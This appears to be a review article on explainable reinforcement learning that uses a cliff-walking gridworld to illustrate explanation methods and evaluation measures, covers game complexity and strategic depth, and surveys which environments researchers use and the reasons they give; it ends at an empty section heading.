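# Choosing Test Environments for Explainable Reinforcement Learning

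## Reinforcement learning agents, explanations and test environments

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is a field of artificial intelligence research on how to make the decisions of reinforcement learning agents understandable to people. An agent is a program that learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. It acts in an environment, usually a game or a simulated task with its own rules. Researchers need an environment to test a new explanation method in, and their choice affects what they can learn about the explanations. The options range from a board of twenty-five squares to war games with hundreds of units.

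Explaining an agent differs from explaining a program that labels photographs. The labelling program learns from immediate feedback on each answer, but an agent's reward can arrive long after the action that earned it, so the agent has to weigh near and distant consequences together. Bekkemoen (2023) argues in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* that methods made for labelling programs cannot explain how an agent does this, so new methods are needed.

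### A grid with a cliff

Cliff walking is a small teaching example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a version on a five-by-five grid. Suppose the agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the three squares between them are cliff.

The state is the information the agent has when it acts, which in this grid is the row and column of its square. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. After each action the environment returns a single number, the reward, which is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering the cliff and −0.02 for any other move. An episode is one run of the game and ends at the goal, in the cliff or after 50 moves. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The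 best policy from the start goes up once, right four times and down once, for a total reward of 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.90.

That total is the value of the starting square, the reward an agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy. Under the best policy the squares have these values:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
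| Row 4 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Row 3 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Row 2 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Row 1 | 0.90 (start) | cliff | cliff | cliff | goal |

Actions have values too. Researchers write Q(s, a) for the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. At the start, Q is 0.90 for up and −1 for right. Often they also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, so that

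Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and E is the average over chance events. The table uses γ = 1. The cliff task in *β-DQN* (2025) has no charge for moves and a γ of 0.9, so a goal ten moves away has a value of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and short routes still win.

A table can hold values for twenty-one squares but not for every possible screen of an arcade game, so agents in larger environments use a neural network to estimate the values or pick the action directly. Nobody can simply read the reasons for a move off the network's weights. But even exact values explain little. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) points out that Q compresses everything the agent has learned about the future into one number. The agent can act on that number, but the number doesn't preserve the reasons behind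 it.

### Kinds of explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts methods by what they explain. It counts 176 works that explain an agent's whole policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a particular stretch of play.

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of the input that most affect the agent's choice. The input must be an image, so this example assumes that the grid is drawn as one and that a network is trained on it. A common method blurs a small patch of the image, measures how much the agent's preferences among actions change, and repeats this across the whole image. An accurate map need not highlight the goal or the cliff. Because the cliff never moves, a network can learn the right action for every square from the agent's position alone, and the map would then leave the cliff dark. A viewer could easily conclude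 from this that the agent is dangerous. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) warns that the conclusions people draw from saliency maps are highly subjective.

Reward decomposition splits the expected reward by source. Earlier researchers used it to speed up learning, and in 2019, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues used it to explain choices. At the start of the grid, going up has an expected reward of 1 from the goal, 0 from the cliff and −0.10 from the penalty for moves, while going right has 0, −1 and 0. Up is better by 1 on the goal and 1 on the cliff, and worse by 0.10 on moves. When there are many sources, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the explanation to the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, and the fewest disadvantages that show why each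 of those advantages is necessary. On this grid one advantage is enough, and the goal and the cliff are equally large, so either can be used. The penalty for moves, the only disadvantage, stays in. Another cliff task, in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), has rewards of 50 for the goal, −100 for the cliff and −1 per move. With those rewards the best route on this grid stays the same, but the cliff becomes the larger advantage, so the shortened explanation compares the cliff with the penalty for moves and leaves out the goal.

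Counterfactual explanations show why an agent did not act differently. One form identifies a small change to the state that would change the action. For example, the agent goes right in row 2, column 4, but would go down if it were one square further along. Another form compares whole paths. Alabdulkarim and colleagues train an extra model for each source of reward, which estimates how strongly that source bears on each state. They then run the agent forward from its own action and from the one the user expected, and compare the two paths. In their example, a robot takes the long way round a wall and a user asks why it did not go up. Q-values alone would show only that the action it took had the higher expected value. Comparing the paths shows that the way up runs close to a staircase, and that the robot has learned to keep away from stairs. This explanation is more useful because the user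 can respond by blocking off the stairs.

Some methods show clips of the agent acting and leave the viewer to form an impression. A well-known rule for choosing the clips, described by Milani and colleagues, ranks states by importance, I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a), the gap between the values of the best and worst available actions. In row 2, column 4, moving right has a value of 0.98 and moving down leads into the cliff, so the importance is 1.98. In the middle of the top row it is 0.04. A summary of the grid would therefore show the agent walking along the cliff edge. It would probably omit the last step into the goal, where the importance is also 0.04, because a wrong move there barely reduces the expected return. Milani and colleagues add that such clips do not show how the moments fit together, and that this problem is worse in complex environments, where the chosen moments can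 be far apart.

A causal explanation traces how an action changes parts of the state and how those changes lead to reward. For the first move on the grid, the chain is short. Moving up puts the agent in a row above the cliff, where it can safely travel right to reach the goal. Some researchers write the chain by hand, and others have a program learn it from recorded play, though a person may still need to choose the variables. The method in *CausalXRL* (2026) relies on experts to choose them, and extending it from a few variables, such as the grid's two, to hundreds remains difficult.

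The last kind replaces the network with a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree. For the grid, the tree needs only two questions. If the agent is in row 1, it goes up. Otherwise, it goes down if it is in column 5 and right if it is not. No policy earns more reward, and anybody can check this one by hand. But it fails on a grid with six columns, where the agent turns down one square too early and falls into the cliff. A rule that referred to the last column instead of column 5 would still work. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* describes the grid in logical terms that include "last", and tests the agent on larger grids, six by six and seven by seven, without retraining it. Milani and colleagues caution that a tree that imitates an existing network only approximates the original policy.

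### Two ways of judging an explanation

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists three measures that need only a computer: the reward an explainable agent collects, the robustness of the explanation to small changes in the input or the model, and fidelity, which is how well the explanation matches what drives the agent's decisions. Researchers can measure a substitute tree's fidelity by counting how often it chooses the same action as the network. Suppose the network goes down instead of right in three squares of the upper rows, where both moves are equally good. The tree and the network then agree on 18 of 21 squares, a fidelity of 86 per cent, although they earn identical rewards. Even agreement on all 21 squares would not prove that the network computes anything like the tree's two questions.

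Sometimes a researcher can do better by comparing an explanation with a known correct answer, the ground truth. Juozapaitis and colleagues chose a cliff grid with a monster, gold and treasure because it was small enough to calculate the true value of every action, separately for each source of reward. Two of their three training methods came very close to the true values. The third produced an agent that stayed directly below the treasure, walking into the wall until time ran out. It did this because, as its decomposed values showed, it expected to collect the gold as well after any action that kept the episode going, although its own policy would never fetch the gold.

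The other measures need human participants. In action prediction, participants say what the agent will do next, for instance which of the four moves it will make from the start. In goal identification, they say which reward an agent learned to pursue. On the grid, one agent might be rewarded for reaching the goal, another for every move it survives, and a third for falling off the cliff. Participants can also look for faults in an agent, such as one trained without the penalty for the cliff. Or they can play the game themselves after seeing the explanations, and the researcher records whether their scores improve. Finally, they can rate how clear, satisfying or trustworthy they found an explanation. The human study in *ReShap* (2026) combines two of these measures in Atari games. Participants work out the agent's action from a readable policy and rate their trust in agents on a five-point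 scale.

Researchers disagree on what to call these measures. Qing and colleagues class action prediction as subjective because it relies on human feedback. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, class it as objective because the answers are right or wrong, and keep "subjective" for ratings. The difference between ratings and right-or-wrong answers matters in practice. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), 100 people received explanations of agents playing Ms Pac-Man, and their ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy. High ratings alone are thus weak evidence that an explanation informs anyone. Many methods lack even ratings, since only 55 of the 238 XRL papers in Saulières's survey, which covers work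 up to 2024, included a user study.

### Families of environments

Most of the environments in XRL research belong to a few families.

- Gridworlds are boards of squares like the cliff grid. MiniGrid, a collection of simple and fast ones, includes tasks with doors and with lava.
- Control tasks involve simple physics: in CartPole the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and in Lunar Lander it fires one of three engines, or none, to set a spacecraft down gently.
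- Atari games are old console games such as Pong, Breakout and Ms Pac-Man, which the agent usually sees as screen images.
- Board games such as chess and Go have players who take turns and see the whole position.
- Real-time strategy (RTS) games, with StarCraft II as the usual example, have players who gather resources, build units and fight, all without taking turns.
- Driving simulators put the agent in control of a car among simulated traffic.

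These families differ in how hard they are for the agent and for a human observer, and researchers have formal measures for some of this difficulty. They also differ in which experiments they permit.

### Method and environment together

An environment limits the questions a researcher can ask. A grid that gives the agent only two coordinates has no image for a saliency map to mark. Reward decomposition suits Lunar Lander, whose reward divides naturally into crashing, landing safely, fuel and a few smaller parts, but not a board game that rewards only winning. Goal identification works only where, as Towers and colleagues put it, the environment supports several meaningful and distinct goals. Action prediction is possible in almost any environment, but it would test very little on the cliff grid. Anyone who can see the cliff and the goal will guess most of the moves without help, so good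 and mediocre explanations would score alike (a ceiling effect). Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a condition with no explanation, which would expose this problem.

The environment also determines which answers anyone can check. Researchers can compute exact values for a small grid but not for an arcade game played from screen images. Milani and colleagues therefore ask for standard test environments that permit comparison with a ground truth where possible, such as tasks simple enough for a decision tree to express the best policy. The choice of environment also limits who can take part in user studies. Almost anybody can follow the cliff grid after a minute's instruction, while a study in a strategy game needs people who know the game or time to teach them. The CausalXRL user study relied on domain experts and had too few of them for a statistical comparison.

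These considerations conflict because the environments that are easiest to check and to staff are the least like the settings where people will need explanations. Gyevnar and Towers call gridworlds and toy tasks a necessary first step and urge the field to move towards environments closer to real use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games. A counterfactual method that helps people predict an agent's behaviour on a grid may also help them in StarCraft II, or it may succeed only because the grid has two coordinates and four actions. The grid experiment cannot show which is true, so its result is evidence only about the method as used on that grid.

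## Measuring how challenging and how strategically deep a game is

A game can be difficult in several senses. It may take a long time for an agent to learn, or for a person to learn. A trained agent's behaviour may be hard to follow even for someone who knows the rules. Or the game may reward strategy so well that players can keep improving for years. These properties do not always occur together. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) points out that the rules of Go fit in a few lines although the game has enormous depth. Snakes and Ladders is also easy to learn, but *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth* (Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2019) describes it as having no depth, since players make no choices that affect the outcome.

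Challenge level is how hard an environment is, and researchers have to state it separately for the agent learning the task and the person who must understand it. Strategic depth is how far play can keep improving through better planning and strategy.

### What makes a task hard for an agent

The simplest measures are counts, such as the branching factor, which is the average number of legal actions in a state. It is four on the cliff grid, and *Measuring Games* (Browne, 2022) gives about 40 for chess and 200 for Go on the full board. The number of possible continuations multiplies with every move, so it also depends on the length of the game. Four moves ahead, there are about 2.6 million in chess and 1.6 billion in Go.

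Hidden information adds a different kind of difficulty. A chess player can choose a move from the board alone, but in Battleships, as Schaul and colleagues note, an agent has to remember what it has seen and form hypotheses about the rest. Opponents and teammates also make a game harder because the agent usually has to predict their actions.

None of these counts measures how the reward reaches the agent. *MDP Playground*, by Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019), generates small artificial tasks in which researchers can adjust one source of difficulty at a time. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards.) The table lists its main dimensions for tasks with discrete states and shows where the cliff grid falls on each.

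| Dimension | Meaning | Cliff grid |
|---|---|---|
| Reward delay | Steps between earning a reward and receiving it | 0 |
| Sequence length | Number of states to visit in the right order for a reward | 1 |
| Reward density | Share of possible sequences that earn a reward | 1 goal in 25 squares |
| Transition noise | Chance that an action leads to a random wrong state | 0 |
| Reward noise | Spread of the random number added to each reward | 0 |
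| Diameter | Largest distance between two states | 8 moves |
| Irrelevant features | Parts of the input with no bearing on reward | None |
| Representation | Form of the input, such as numbers or images | Two coordinates |

The delay before a reward is easy to confuse with the length of the action sequence needed to earn it. In the arcade game Space Invaders, the reward is delayed because a shot earns points only when it hits. The agent's actions in the meantime don't affect those points, but the delay can lead the agent to credit the wrong actions. A tennis serve involves a sequence of movements that all contribute to the point.

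Rajan and colleagues ran experiments on tasks with eight states, two of which end the episode. With a sequence length of three, the other six states allow 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 sequences without repeats, and at a reward density of 0.25, 30 of them are rewarded. If the reward also arrives one step late, the agent needs its last four observations and actions to choose perfectly. A complete training run on one of these tasks took about 35 seconds on one laptop core, while a run on an Atari game took four days of processor time, roughly ten thousand times as long.

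This control would suit explanation research because the task's designer knows which features do not affect reward. But Rajan and colleagues made the tool to help design and debug agents, and they do not test explanations with it.

Theory offers little help with larger environments. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports that the theory of hardness is rich for tasks with a finite number of states and actions but almost absent for other tasks, where benchmark designers had relied on their own experience. According to *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025), the more general measures still require too much computation for the environments researchers care about, and the measures for small tasks leave out the difficulty of learning a useful representation from raw input. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) proposes an information-based score that does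 not depend on the learning algorithm, and one version of it corresponded well with how solvable tasks were in practice.

The other option is to train an agent and look at its learning curve. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (2019) compares the difficulty of two rules by the level of performance an agent reaches on each and how fast it gets there. The curve depends on both the agent and the task, so a different learning algorithm could change which rule appears harder.

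### What makes a game, or an agent, hard for people

People and agents can find different games hard, so the safest way to compare them is to have both play the same games. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 new text games whose rules the players had to discover. The agents were language models that learned from records of earlier attempts, without further training. The top human result peaked higher than the best model (84.3 against 80.1) but averaged lower over all attempts (53.5 against 61.0). Li and colleagues also labelled five of the games as especially hard based on trial runs by agents, so people might have picked a different five.

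In most explanation studies, people watch an agent instead of playing, so the relevant difficulty is how hard the agent's behaviour is to follow. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) asked 86 people to predict an agent's next move in a four-in-a-row game on a board of 36 squares. Ten people got the first prediction right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. Random guessing would produce two or three correct answers for each prediction. The game, agent and participants stayed the same, so the difficulty of following an agent depends heavily on the position, and a researcher cannot determine it from the rules.

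Right-or-wrong scoring also hides how wrong a prediction was. Koujalgi and colleagues therefore give partial credit using the agent's own values. If the agent chooses action â and the participant predicts a, the loss in value is

LV = V(â) − V(a).

In row 2, column 2 of the cliff grid, the agent goes right, which is worth 0.94. A participant who predicts up has chosen an action worth 0.90, only 0.04 less. One who predicts down, into the cliff, has chosen an action worth 1.94 less, and has misunderstood the agent much more seriously.

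### Strategic depth as a ladder

The usual way to measure depth is to count levels of skill. *Depth in Strategic Games* (Lantz, Isaksen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "strategy ladder" for a ranked series of imperfect strategies, each stronger than the last and each needing more computation or memory. It defines a deep game as one with a long ladder. Lantz and colleagues suggest plotting strength against those resources. In a shallow game, the curve ends early because the best strategy is simple.

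Counting the steps requires a scale, and most researchers use Elo ratings, which come from chess. The gap D between two players' ratings follows from P, the share of games the stronger one wins, with a draw counting as half a win:

D = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)).

On the Elo scale, a player who wins 75 per cent of the time is 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points, ahead of the opponent. If a game spans 1,900 points from random play to the best play known, it has about ten such steps, enough for a ranking of eleven players in which each beats the next in three games out of four.

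Chess has at least that many. The chess program Stockfish has 21 skill settings, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) gives approximate ratings of 1,320 for the lowest and at least 3,200 for the highest. That range covers nearly ten steps and starts well above random play. The settings are a poor unit of depth because they are unevenly spaced. The lowest five gaps average 177 rating points and the other fifteen about 66.

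The number of steps also depends on the win rate that defines them, so a depth figure means little without that threshold. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) uses 60 per cent, which corresponds to 70 points and gives the 1,900-point game 27 steps instead of ten. The paper's lower bounds on depth are 40 for Go, 16 for chess, 8 for checkers, 4 for backgammon and 1 for poker.

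Many XRL environments have no opponent, so there is no win rate. Researchers can instead measure how much higher a strong player scores than a weak one. On the cliff grid, the decision tree with two questions already earns the maximum score of 0.90, so the environment has few levels of skill.

### Why size is not depth

The number of possible states is an imperfect measure of a game's depth. Each of the nine squares in noughts and crosses is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the board. The 36-square board in the study by Koujalgi and colleagues can be filled in 3³⁶, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, ways. Many of these arrangements can never occur in play. In noughts and crosses, only 6,046 are consistent with players taking turns, and some of those are also impossible because the game would already have ended.

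Even with a correct count, we would know little about a game's strategy. Browne tested Last Chance Saloon, a game in which players fill an eight-by-eight board with pieces and then roll a die to decide who wins. The board can be filled in about 3.4 × 10³⁰ ways, but every way of playing is equally good. Similarly, if the first player to take the top left corner of the 36-square board won, the number of ways to fill the board would stay the same, but the best strategy would be just to take that corner.

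A game without luck can still be shallow. *Quantifying Skill and Chance* (Silver, 2025) scores games from −1 for pure luck to +1 for pure skill, and gives both chess and noughts and crosses +1.

### Where the ladder fails

The length of the ladder depends on which players are included. In an example from Cauwet and colleagues, each player has a number and signals it through early moves in a harmless part of the board. A player who sees a lower number than their own resigns. If there is room to signal b bits, this produces 2ᵇ players, each of whom almost always beats the next, though all of them play terribly. Cauwet and colleagues conclude that depth makes no sense without some restriction on the set of players. The measure also fails for contests without any strategy, since a contest won by whoever was born first has an extremely long ladder.

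Luck and repetition also distort the count. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, a post in an online forum, describes two variants of chess. In "deca-chess", whoever wins more of ten games wins the match. A player who wins 60 per cent of single games would win about 73 per cent of matches, assuming no game is drawn and a tied match counts as half a win. In "coin-chess", a three-sided coin decides whether one player wins, the other wins, or they play a normal game of chess. Even a perfect player would win only two thirds of the time against a hopeless one, so the game has no 75 per cent step. Yet both variants require the same knowledge of chess as the ordinary game. The post suggests measuring depth in units of effort instead, by comparing the gap between the best and worst players with the gap between one player's careless and careful play.

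Chance also makes ratings slow to measure. *Adapting Skill Ratings to Luck-Based Hidden-Information Games* (2025) simulated six strategies for a game of luck and hidden information and found that the ratings began to settle only after about 5,000 games.

A ladder also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock paper scissors breaks this rule because its moves beat each other in a cycle, and parts of more serious games break it too. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, examined nine games and found many cycles among players of middling strength and few among the very strong or very weak. A single rating is therefore least informative for middling players, where an agent may win because its style counters its opponent's.

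Finally, the players have to be able to finish the game. In *MINDGAMES* (2026), language models played several social and strategic games. In one of them, Secret Mafia, failures typically ended play in under three turns, while a normal game lasts eight to twelve, so the rankings mostly reflected who avoided errors. As a rule of thumb, the paper proposes distrusting a ranking as a measure of strategy when more than about 30 per cent of games contain errors and the median game ends before half its expected length.

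### Estimating depth with programs

Because human ratings exist for few games, several researchers use programs of known strength as the players. Most of these programs rely on Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations. More simulations generally make a stronger player. *Mortar* (2026), a system that invents games, uses three tree-search players with increasing numbers of simulations, a player that moves at random and a player that does nothing. A new game scores well if the five players rank in the expected order.

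Liu, Togelius and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving Game Skill-Depth using General Video Game AI Agents*, applied the idea to 14,400 variants of one space battle game. They played a tree search program against a simple one that constantly rotates and shoots, and used the tree search program's win rate as an approximate measure of depth. The win rate, measured over 69 games per variant, ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. The penalty for firing a missile affected it most, while ship speed hardly mattered. This result exposes a weakness in the method, because the simple program fires whenever it can, whatever the penalty, so a higher penalty makes it lose more often without necessarily making the game deeper. With only two players, the experiment can also establish at most one step of a ladder.

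Browne's test, which uses more steps, matches a tree search program against a copy with twice as many simulations, then doubles both simulation counts and repeats. If the stronger copy keeps winning, more search still improves play. In simple games, the two soon play equally well. The test took 20 seconds for most small games, four hours for chess and twelve for full-size Go, and the result depends on how long it runs. The doublings also do not correspond neatly to Elo steps, since *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) notes that searching deeper brings diminishing gains in strength.

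Researchers disagree more fundamentally about what such tests measure. A game that rewards only brute calculation would do well on Browne's test, because more calculation keeps winning, but Lantz and colleagues consider such games shallow. For them, depth comes from strategies built on knowledge and insight, where a rule of thumb can replace a great deal of search. Browne partly agrees, saying that the test detects room for strategies to exist but does not find them. Lantz and colleagues' view is more useful for explanation research, since one can tell a person a rule of thumb but not a million simulated continuations. *Measuring strategic depth in games using hierarchical knowledge bases* comes closest to measuring this kind of depth directly. It extracts rules from records of play and judges depth by their number and specificity, but the trial covered only three arcade-style games.

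### A vocabulary for board games

To explain a strategy, a researcher also needs words for it. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) defines 428 concepts in terms that players and designers use. It sorts them into seven categories: properties, equipment, rules, mathematics, metrics, visual style and implementation. A program called Ludii detects many of them from a game's written rules. For example, it records "hop capture" if the rules contain a hopping move that removes a piece. Some concepts apply to single moves and positions as well as to whole games, so an explanation could describe a move as a hop capture instead of giving a pair of coordinates.

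The vocabulary also includes branching factor and game length, but Ludii has to play a game many times to estimate them. Each published value comes from 10,000 games played with random moves, and Piette and colleagues warn that different players would produce different values. They suggest using the concepts to explain AI techniques but do not try it.

### What depth offers an explanation study, and what it costs

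XRL researchers have so far used the simple measures more. Koujalgi and colleagues analyse one game with 36 squares to choose from and another with four actions, and they use prediction tasks to measure how well people follow the agent. User studies of simple games that include agents of graded skill use a few skill levels. The tests from Liu and colleagues, Browne and *Mortar* are for designing or comparing games, and none involves an explanation.

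Deep games are useful test environments because their agents can have behavior worth explaining. A strong player gives up a piece now for a better position later, or prepares several moves ahead, and an explanation can help people see why. The cliff grid requires almost no strategy of this kind. For a similar reason, researchers have used Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, to test whether agents plan.

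An agent can play a strategically deep game with a simple strategy. The rotating and shooting program of Liu and colleagues follows a one-line policy in all 14,400 variants, so it would be as easy to explain in the deepest variant as in the shallowest. A researcher who wants plans to explain therefore has to check how skilled the agent is, for instance by playing it against opponents of known strength.

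Deeper games take longer, both to train the agent and to teach the participants. Koujalgi and colleagues chose their board partly because its strategy is much easier to understand than that of Go, but their sessions, which included two tasks besides prediction, still took two hours. Fewer people can judge a stronger agent. Stockfish's setting 5, at about 2,204 points, already plays better than most club players, and about five of the ten steps between its lowest and highest settings are above that. Most people who watch an agent on those upper steps cannot tell a brilliant move from a blunder, so they also cannot tell whether an explanation of the move is right.

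## Which environments researchers use and the reasons they give

Researchers mostly test explanation methods in games, often simple ones. Surveys of the field count the environments but rarely record why anyone chose them. The reasons come from individual papers, which usually give them in a sentence or two.

### What the surveys count

*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) sorts 59 papers from 2019 to 2022 by application. Video games accounted for 27 of them, or 46 per cent. Another 16 papers dealt with guiding vehicles such as drones and cars, 7 with control systems such as traffic lights, 6 with robot arms, 2 with communication networks and 1 with medicine. The video game group includes CartPole, a taxi driving around a grid and StarCraft II, so the count doesn't indicate how hard the tasks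 were.

Bekkemoen's review gives more detail, with an appendix that lists the environments used in all 189 studies and marks which ones had a user study. Eighteen of the studies built readable policies, such as decision trees or formulas. Of these, seven used a version of CartPole, one used StarCraft II, and two included a user study. Bekkemoen writes that many of the 189 studies used games or toy environments (small tasks with no practical use of their own), and that most relied on measures that need only a computer. The review leaves out work on several agents learning together, so it may undercount team games.

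Other reviews also found few user studies, although they selected their papers differently. Saulières's survey of 238 XRL papers includes 55 user studies (23 per cent). Hickling and colleagues found that only a few of the 59 papers they reviewed tested explanations on people, and few of those had enough participants to support a conclusion. They also describe an earlier review of 25 papers from 2017 to 2019 by Wells and Bednarz, who were disappointed by how little testing there was. None of these counts includes papers published after 2024.

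Saulières also counted the papers that compared their explanations with those of another XRL method, and again found 55. For the other 183, readers cannot tell whether another method would have done as well in the same environment.

Researchers also tend to use different types of explanation in different environments. Hickling and colleagues found that saliency maps were popular in video games, where the agent often sees images, and absent from the seven papers on control systems, where it receives sensor readings. Four of those seven used SHAP, a method that scores how much each input contributed to a decision. Decision trees were popular in games but less common in vehicle guidance, where the agents were more complicated and harder to imitate. Comparing the success of saliency maps and SHAP across these papers would tell us little because researchers applied them to different tasks.

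### Games that people already understand

In 2011, Schaul and colleagues made a general case for testing AI with games. People understand games, they argue, so an observer can easily see what an agent is doing and how well, or play against it to find out. A game's score also provides a ready-made reward. Because designers expect people to learn by playing, even weak agents can make some progress and strong ones can keep improving. Games are also fast, and one version of Super Mario Bros ran a couple of hundred games per second. Physical robots are slower, more expensive and worse in several other ways.

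Schaul and colleagues wanted to measure general intelligence, not explanations, and one of their reasons for using games no longer holds. In 2011 they could cite Go and StarCraft as games where programs were far worse than the best players. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the company's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, ranked in the top 0.2 per cent of players in 2019. These games are now more useful for explanation research because people can learn from how the agents play.

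Hickling and colleagues give similar reasons for the popularity of games in XRL. They add that researchers can adjust a game's difficulty, that fixed rules make explanations easier to extract, and that the many earlier papers on games make comparisons easy. Each new paper on Atari games strengthens this last reason for using them.

People who understand a game can still misunderstand an agent that plays it. Someone who knows Ms Pac-Man can see that the agent is moving away from a ghost, but may wrongly assume that it has the same reason a person would. In one StarCraft II study that Hickling and colleagues review, participants attributed human motives to the agent, such as being scared of certain enemies.

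*Can you see how I learn?* (2025), a study of people watching agents learn, used a modified version of FrozenLake, an eight-by-eight gridworld, and a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. The researchers presented the agents in both as service robots doing everyday jobs, partly so that participants would be less inclined to treat them as human and partly to make the tasks more realistic. A researcher who finds a gridworld too abstract can thus change how it looks to participants and keep its simple rules.

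### Expert players and commentators

Penney, Dodge and colleagues explained in *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (2021) why they chose StarCraft II to study how people explain a player's actions. Real-time strategy games are among the hardest environments for AI because agents must plan against opponents who act at the same time and whose moves they can only partly see. The researchers chose StarCraft II over other games in the genre, which are also hard, for more practical reasons.

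StarCraft II has professional commentators, known as shoutcasters, who explain matches live. Because people pay for this commentary, Penney and colleagues treat it as a sample of explanations that viewers value. They analysed 1,024 explanations by 16 commentators from ten tournament matches. They could do this without building an explanation system, and the results could guide the design of one. The game also has mature tools for examining recorded matches, similar to those the commentators use, so participants in another study by Penney and colleagues could investigate a match much as a commentator would. DeepMind had also released software for developing StarCraft agents and had then built AlphaStar, which provided a strong agent to study.

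Chess and Go also have expert commentary, but Lunar Lander has no professional commentators. Researchers who want to know what a good explanation contains before testing whether a program can produce one therefore have only a few games to choose from. The players in those ten matches were human, though, and an agent may play in ways that commentators have never had to explain. Penney and colleagues found that even very experienced people struggled to judge some of AlphaStar's unconventional behaviour.

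### Tasks that participants can learn quickly

Other researchers choose a task because it is easy to teach. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of whether an agent is acting safely. They ran their user study in Navigation 2, where the agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or boundaries. They write that it is complex enough for the purpose but lets participants concentrate on safety without the distraction of learning the environment.

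This reason makes sense because the participants already had a lot to learn. Before answering any questions, they read about the safety constraints, possible attacks on the agent, Q-values and other terms. They then watched three videos of the agent, with and without an attack. A complicated game would have given them more rules to learn. The simple task also helped keep the study affordable. The 270 participants, 30 in each of nine conditions, received a base payment of $1.50 each, for a total of $405 before bonuses.

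Participants need more teaching when a task is unfamiliar. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), two agents search a simulated disaster site, clear rubble and rescue victims. Participants had to work through slides and a tutorial before they saw any questions, so that they would understand how the environment worked.

Richer environments can still fit into a short session if participants are asked a narrow enough question. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) used a modified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, with 70 online participants who were not AI experts. The median session took 21 minutes. Participants had to work out which features of the agent's surroundings had led it to do something unexpected, so they needed to understand only one situation at a time rather than a strategy for the whole game.

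Software is also making such studies easier to run. *NiceWebRL* (2025) is a Python library that lets people use reinforcement learning environments online if the environments are written in Jax, a system for fast numerical computing. Its demonstrations include a gridworld, the Minecraft-like game Craftax and the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The library saves researchers from building an interface for each environment, but they still have to teach participants the rules.

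Reasons like these are weak evidence of how researchers choose environments, because researchers write them down after choosing and may leave out the deciding one. For example, Navigation 2 was already a benchmark for the safety methods that Shefin and colleagues wanted to compare, which would have been reason enough to use it. Even a sincere reason does not show that the choice affected the results. Shefin and colleagues did not repeat their study in a game like StarCraft II, so they cannot know whether participants would have been distracted there or would have ranked the explanations differently. Penney and colleagues studied only StarCraft II, so they also cannot know whether a different environment would have changed their results.

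### Two tasks to offset familiarity

Familiarity makes an environment easier to use but can distort the results, since someone who has played a game for years may understand an agent without any explanation. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) give this as their reason for using two tasks in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*. One was city driving in the simulator Carla, with 150 agent-controlled cars and 30 pedestrians. The other was a small StarCraft II battle in which agents controlled one of the two teams. All 14 participants did both tasks. Seven developed reinforcement learning agents, and the other seven used the agents those developers had built.

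Participants did better with the new explanation system than with an older method in both tasks, so familiarity with one task cannot explain the whole result. The second task is only a partial safeguard, because a participant might be both an experienced driver and a StarCraft player, and a few such people could matter in a group of 14. Each participant used both explanation methods, so a StarCraft expert was an expert in both conditions. But experts might do well whatever explanation they get, and the measured difference between the methods would then be too small. Researchers could check for this by recording each participant's experience and comparing novices with experts, but they would need a larger sample.

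### Toy tasks and realistic ones

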